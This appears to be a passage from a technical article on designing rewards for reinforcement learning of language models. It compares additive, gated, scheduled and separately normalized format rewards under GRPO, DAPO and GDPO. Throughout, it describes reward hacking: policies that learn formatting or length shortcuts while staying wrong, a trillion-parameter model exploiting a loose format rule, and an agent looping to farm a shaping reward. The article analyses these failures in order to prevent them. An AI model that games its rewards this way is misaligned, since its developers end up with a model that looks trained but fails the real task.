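Supervised examples and schedules don't need rows of their own. If worked examples have already taught the format, all eight answers follow it, so the two right ones get +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58, whatever the format weight. A schedule moves training from one row to another.

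### A smaller format weight

With equal weights, the tidy wrong answers get a positive advantage. A format weight of 0.1 makes it negative. In general, a tidy wrong answer scores below its group's average when

w(1 − p_f) < p_c

where w is the format weight, the correctness weight is 1, and p_f and p_c are the shares of tidy and right answers in the group. Any weight below 0.5 is small enough for the eight answers here. If 30% of answers were tidy and 1% were right, the weight would have to be below 0.014.

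Small format weights are still in use. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, weights correctness at 0.9 and format at 0.1. The stated aim is to put correctness first while keeping a small incentive for answers the extractor can read. On the eight answers, these weights give almost the same advantages as those in the second row.

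The weight has no effect when a group contains no right answer, because it cancels in GRPO's division. Dynamic sampling, part of the DAPO algorithm, can exclude such groups. As Zhang, Deng and colleagues describe it, DAPO trains on a group only if it contains both right and wrong answers. DAPO's developers wanted to avoid groups in which every advantage is zero. But their test counts right answers instead of comparing total rewards, so it would also discard groups whose answers differ only in format.

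Combining this filter with a small weight removes most of the shortcut but requires extra sampling. At a 1% success rate, the training program would have to generate about 13 groups of eight for each one it kept.

Without such a filter, the evidence that small weights help is weak. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of an easy length reward, only cutting it to a quarter clearly changed answer length.

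### A gate on correctness

A gate pays for format only when the answer is right:

R = C(1 + λF)

C is 1 for a right answer, F is 1 for the right format, and λ sets the size of the format bonus. The table uses λ = 1. Wrong answers now get the same advantage whether or not they have the right format, which removes the shortcut.

In the two-switch model, the expected reward is p_c(1 + λp_f), and the push toward format is

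λ · p_c · p_f(1 − p_f)

Giving the format bonus only to correct answers multiplies the additive reward's push toward the format by the chance of being correct. At a 1% success rate and λ = 1, the push falls from 0.21 to 0.0021. Format then takes about 80 units of time to reach one half, compared with 3.6 under the additive reward. Correctness takes about 81 units, compared with 108, because a correct answer now also makes the format bonus available.

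GRPO makes the format bonus weaker still. If a group of eight contains one right answer, that answer gets a reward of 1 or 1 + λ, depending on its format, and the other seven get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so the right answer's advantage is +2.65 with or without the bonus. The bonus has an effect only if the group contains at least two right answers and only some of them have the required format. At a 1% success rate, fewer than 3 groups in 1,000 contain at least two right answers.

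A gate can therefore bring back the cold start. In about 92% of groups, every answer would be wrong and score zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them, whereas the additive reward at least taught it the format. For the same reason, the multiplier in SO-Bench couldn't teach a model to read values it rarely got right.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends a gate for format rewards. For a search agent, a model that looks up information before it answers, he uses a smoother gate, which multiplies rewards for good search behavior by F1·sigmoid(F1). He illustrates the problem with a drawing of a format reward that climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero. Because the drawing isn't based on data from a run, it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

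Liu, Dong and colleagues provide better evidence, although it concerns length rather than format. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared a reward for every short answer with a reward for short answers that were also right. They tested both rewards with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, their method of normalizing each reward component separately.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the length limit | AMC accuracy | Olympiad accuracy |
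|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 59.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 59.7% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 60.8% |

The gate kept the policy from maximizing the length reward at the start, and correctness dipped only slightly. The gate also made the weights work as intended, so lowering the gated reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

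The effect on accuracy was less consistent. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but slightly lowered it on the other two tests in the table. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on all three. The largest gain, 4.6 points on AIME, equals between one and two of the test's 30 problems, although the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each.

These results may not transfer fully to format requirements, because a length limit conflicts directly with correctness, while requiring the last line to begin with "Answer:" hardly does.

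### No format reward

With a strict extractor, gating the format bonus on correctness is the same as having no format reward. The extractor marks badly formatted answers wrong, so every correct answer also gets the bonus. The reward becomes (1 + λ)C, where C is the correctness reward and λ is the bonus weight, and GRPO cancels the factor of 1 + λ when it normalizes rewards.

The policy can still learn the format, because only tidy answers can earn a reward. In the fourth row of the table, the tidy right answer gets +2.65 and the untidy right one gets −0.38. A single tidy right answer is enough to teach the format, whereas the gate with a lenient extractor needs two right answers in different formats.

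The disadvantage of leaving out the format reward depends on how often the model already uses the format. The next table shows how long correctness takes to reach one half in the two-switch model, with a 1% starting success rate and a strict extractor throughout.

| Outputs in the right format at the start | With an equal format reward | Without a format reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 116 | 259 |
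| 90% | 111 | 119 |

The format reward more than halves the time if the model rarely uses the format, but makes little difference if the model nearly always does. This analysis assumes that learning the format never harms correctness, so it can't show the risks of a format reward.

The conditions in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) were like those in the second row. The reward was 1 for a right answer inside the answer tags and 0 for everything else. The prompt explained the tags and already included the opening reasoning tag. The untrained model followed the format with high probability, and its use of the format rose quickly during training.

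Zhang, Deng and colleagues write in their survey that this project's format reward reached its maximum within about 60 steps. But according to the project's paper, there was no format reward, and the chart shows the percentage of responses in the right format. The survey probably refers to that percentage. If so, the project is evidence that rewarding correctness can teach a format, but it can't be used as evidence that a format reward is harmless.

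Other choices made rewarded answers easier to find. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and removed problems that a model never solved. If 0.3% of outputs are both tidy and correct, about 17% of groups of 64 contain at least one such output, compared with about 2.4% of groups of eight. They also used PPO, which doesn't need to compare answers within a group. Training reward rose steadily in all four of their models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the approach isn't limited to large models.

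*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares training with and without a format rule. One reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The other also gave −1 to any response that didn't follow the required format (for example, a boxed answer). With the format rule, Llama 3.1 8B soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5 7B followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter.

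The eight answers suggest one reason for the harm to Llama. Suppose a tidy answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and any untidy answer scores −1. The untidy right answer then gets an advantage of −0.90, while the tidy wrong ones get +0.54. A model that often solves problems without boxing the answer would learn to avoid some of its successful reasoning. This can't easily explain Qwen's later decline, since Qwen already boxed its answers.

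Because the comparison tests a severe penalty rather than a small bonus, it is stronger evidence for using a lenient extractor with a weak model than for removing every format reward.

Some large projects keep a format rule. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, compares two. The first required only the reasoning tags. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found that the model was exploiting the loose rule. The second rule, which they used in every stage of training, also required the response to end properly and gave no credit if either requirement was missed. Because this rule makes form a condition for other rewards, much as a strict extractor does, its use is not evidence for rewarding form on its own.

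### Teaching the format first

Worked examples can teach the format before reinforcement learning begins. Once every output follows the format, they all receive the same format reward, which cancels, so GRPO compares them only on correctness. With a strict extractor, the policy is also rewarded for correct answers that it would otherwise have written in a form the extractor can't read.

Verma recommends such a warm-up partly because it is an easy way to find mistakes in the data or the training program. In one run on a few hundred worked solutions, the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% over 313 steps. But the program gives the model the correct preceding tokens in this test, and a model that predicts the next token well can still write unusable answers. Verma therefore advises also checking the complete outputs that the model writes on its own.

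The drawback is that the examples teach more than format. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 15,000 short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps, then trained each version by reinforcement learning. Both versions started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the original model but peaked lower, and the 500-step version peaked lowest.

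The warm-up also limited useful reasoning habits. During reinforcement learning, the original model became much more likely to check its work or go back and try another method. The fine-tuned versions did so less, perhaps because the worked solutions were short and direct. Examples that taught the tags but varied in their reasoning might avoid this, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Fading the easy reward

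A schedule can reward format early and then phase that reward out. The policy can then learn the format during a cold start without being rewarded for well-formatted wrong answers for the whole run. Feng, Wang and colleagues used a similar adaptive schedule for function calls.

The first phase can perhaps be short, since most of the gain from Xin and colleagues' format-only training came within about 15 steps. However, their model could already solve many of the problems, so a weaker model might need longer.

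A model may stop using the required format after the format reward ends unless something else preserves it. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, for example, largely stopped using its answer tags when only right answers earned a reward. A schedule should therefore end with a strict extractor if other software needs the format.

The format reward in a schedule's first phase can also strengthen a harmful habit, such as skipping the working, which later training then has to correct.

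### Training the harder rule first

Rho (2025), in *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR*, used the opposite order. In the game, each player must give a noun that starts with the last syllable of the previous word. Some syllables change at the start of a Korean word, under what Rho calls the initial-sound rule. For example, a player can follow *mulliryang* with *yangsu*, since *ryangsu* isn't a valid noun.

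Rho's first reward gave 1 point for repeating the last syllable exactly and another if the result was a noun. The model learned to repeat the syllable but didn't learn the initial-sound rule. Rho attributes this to a conflict between an easy rule and a hard one, and found that changing the reward sizes didn't help.

The reward formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the reward was highest for the wrong output. The invalid *ryangsu* gets 1 point for its first syllable, while the valid *yangsu* gets 0 because the noun point also requires an exact repetition. No positive weights could make the valid word score higher.

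Rho then gave a point for applying the initial-sound rule and allowed the noun point as well, so *yangsu* scored 2 and *ryangsu* still scored 1. The correct form now scored highest, but the model's failures on this rule didn't start to decrease until about halfway through the 4,000 training steps. With only four rollouts per prompt, all four would often repeat the syllable and get the same score.

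To give the model more practice, Rho started with only prompts where the rule applied and added the others later. The 7-billion-parameter model then learned the rule quickly. At first it made more mistakes on ordinary words, but these mistakes fell sharply once ordinary words were added to the training data. Against a program that chose words from a dictionary, the model lasted somewhat longer in each game. Its win rate was highest when Rho combined all his changes, but this measure was noisy.

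Rho also increased the proportion of prompts that needed the rule, so the order may not explain the whole improvement. He reordered the prompts, not the rewards. The first stage still gave a point for repeating the syllable, but the model no longer saw prompts on which repeating it earned full marks.

This method doesn't transfer directly to format rewards, because a correctly formatted wrong answer earns the format point on every problem. A designer could instead train correctness first with a lenient extractor and introduce the format later. Rho cites Freitag and colleagues for the reverse order, in which simple rewards come first to help a policy find successful behavior sooner. The better order probably depends on whether the easy skill helps the policy learn the hard one, as valid tool calls do, or competes with it, as repeating the syllable does.

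### Normalizing each component separately

The equal-sum reward gives the untidy right answer and the tidy wrong answers the same advantage, +0.38, because each totals 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to write image captions, proves in general that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with equal totals.

GDPO avoids this by normalizing each component within the group before adding them:

A_i = w_c(c_i − mean(c)) / std(c) + w_f(f_i − mean(f)) / std(f)

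The method then rescales the results across the whole batch. Of the eight answers, fewer are correct than tidy, so correctness counts for more. The untidy correct answer gets +0.52, and the tidy wrong ones each get +0.30.

GDPO is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the shortcut, because a tidy wrong answer still gets a positive advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that a model often concentrates on a much easier objective "regardless of the assigned weights", so they recommend gating the easier reward.

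In the mathematics experiments, GDPO didn't prevent the early drop in correctness as a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the length limit. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps. The final AIME score was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO, compared with 29.8% before training.

GDPO also did better than GRPO on function calls, averaged over five runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy was 32.8% and GRPO's was 30.2%, while their rates of correct formatting were 80.7% and 76.3%. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model.

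In a coding experiment, the policy already received a reward for passing tests and a gated reward for length. The researchers added a third for code that ran without errors, which even a program that does nothing can earn. With GDPO, errors became less common on all four sets of problems, but the share of tests passed fell slightly on three and by 3.3 points on the fourth. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four. Normalizing rewards separately, as GDPO does, therefore doesn't guarantee that an extra easy reward will leave performance on the main task intact.

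Other projects have adopted GDPO. *Decomposer* (2026), which translates symbolic music into programs, describes it as a way to keep high-variance reward components from dominating the total.

Verma reports four failed attempts with a very similar method, which he also calls GDPO. He says it is his own version, not the NVIDIA method by Liu, Dong and colleagues, but elsewhere in the same chapter he calls it a published method. His search agent had five reward components, including answer quality, use of evidence and search cost.

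| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five components, normalized separately | Failed |
| G2 | Components for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Gated strategy components | Ran out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | Rewards based on a search budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma concludes that normalizing each reward component separately doesn't suit his task because the components are correlated. For example, an agent that searches thoroughly tends to find better answers but also costs more. He argues that separate normalization made the components' training signals partly cancel.

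But a summed reward has the same conflict between quality and cost, and the two rewards in the mathematics experiments also competed. Dilution seems a more likely explanation, and Verma mentions it too. Normalization gives a minor component, such as redundancy, the same spread as answer quality, so with five equal weights the minor components together could easily outweigh answer quality.

Verma's runs are also hard to compare with those of Liu, Dong and colleagues because he gives no accuracy figures and one run ended because of a memory problem. His account of the method doesn't mention rescaling across the batch, and Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without that step. His successful baseline also combined a gate with a method for keeping outputs varied, so its advantage may not come from summing the rewards. Another team chose NVIDIA's version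 for a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). Verma's failures are a reason to test the method carefully, but they don't rule it out for search.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress caused problems long before language-model training. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

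Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 1, moving away from the goal costs exactly as much as moving toward it earns, so a loop earns nothing.

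Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

For a language model, a state is the prompt and the text so far. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole output add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

because everything in between cancels. All rollouts for a prompt have the same start. The guarantee also needs every finished output to have the same potential, usually zero, or the extra reward would favor some endings over others.

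A bonus for final format breaks this condition because it gives a well-formatted ending a higher value than a badly formatted one. To meet the condition, the designer could add a point when the policy writes "Answer:" but would have to subtract it when the output ends. The bonus would then guide the policy during generation without adding to the total reward.

A potential-based shaping bonus would not help GRPO with a single score per output, because every rollout for a prompt would receive the same extra total, which cancels out of the advantage. Such shaping can help only a method that gives separate credit to different parts of an output.

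The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not whether training finds it. An additive format reward falls outside the guarantee, but it changes the best policy only when format and correctness conflict, for example when a token limit leaves room for the working or the tags but not both. Runs that stall with perfect format usually do so because right answers are too rare, a problem the theorem does not address.

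### What to log

Total reward doesn't show whether the policy has learned the shortcut. With an equally weighted sum of format and correctness rewards, an average of 1 could mean that every answer is well formatted but wrong, or that every answer is badly formatted but right. A developer should therefore plot each component separately, before weighting or gating. Once gated, a format reward can stay low either because the policy ignores the format or because its answers are wrong.

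The developer also needs a correctness score on problems outside the training set, from an extractor that doesn't depend on the trained format, and should run the untrained model through the same test. In one of Verma's evaluations, the trained model looked broken because a 512-token limit cut off its reasoning before it gave an answer, and the extractor picked up an intermediate number instead. With a longer limit, no separate reasoning stage and an extractor that read only boxed answers, it scored 90.5% on 200 problems, only two more correct answers than the untrained model's 89.5%.

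Developers should also measure the share of groups in which all rollouts have the same reward, both for correctness and for the total. In the two-switch example, most groups initially contain rollouts that differ in format, but few contain rollouts that differ in correctness, so the total alone makes the training signal look plentiful. If correctness varies in almost no groups, the policy has little chance to learn the task, however fast its total reward rises.

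A technical fault can also give every answer in a group the same score. In Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every output, so every answer failed. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced the share of cut-off outputs to about 3%, and the final version earned 2.96 of roughly 3 possible points. Before changing the training algorithm, he recommends looking for cut-off outputs, then checking the extractor, then checking the variation within groups.

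For agents, the number of turns per task may give an earlier warning. Verma reports that in his four failed GDPO runs, this number rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. His rule of thumb is to save a checkpoint and intervene when the number exceeds 1.5 times its normal level.
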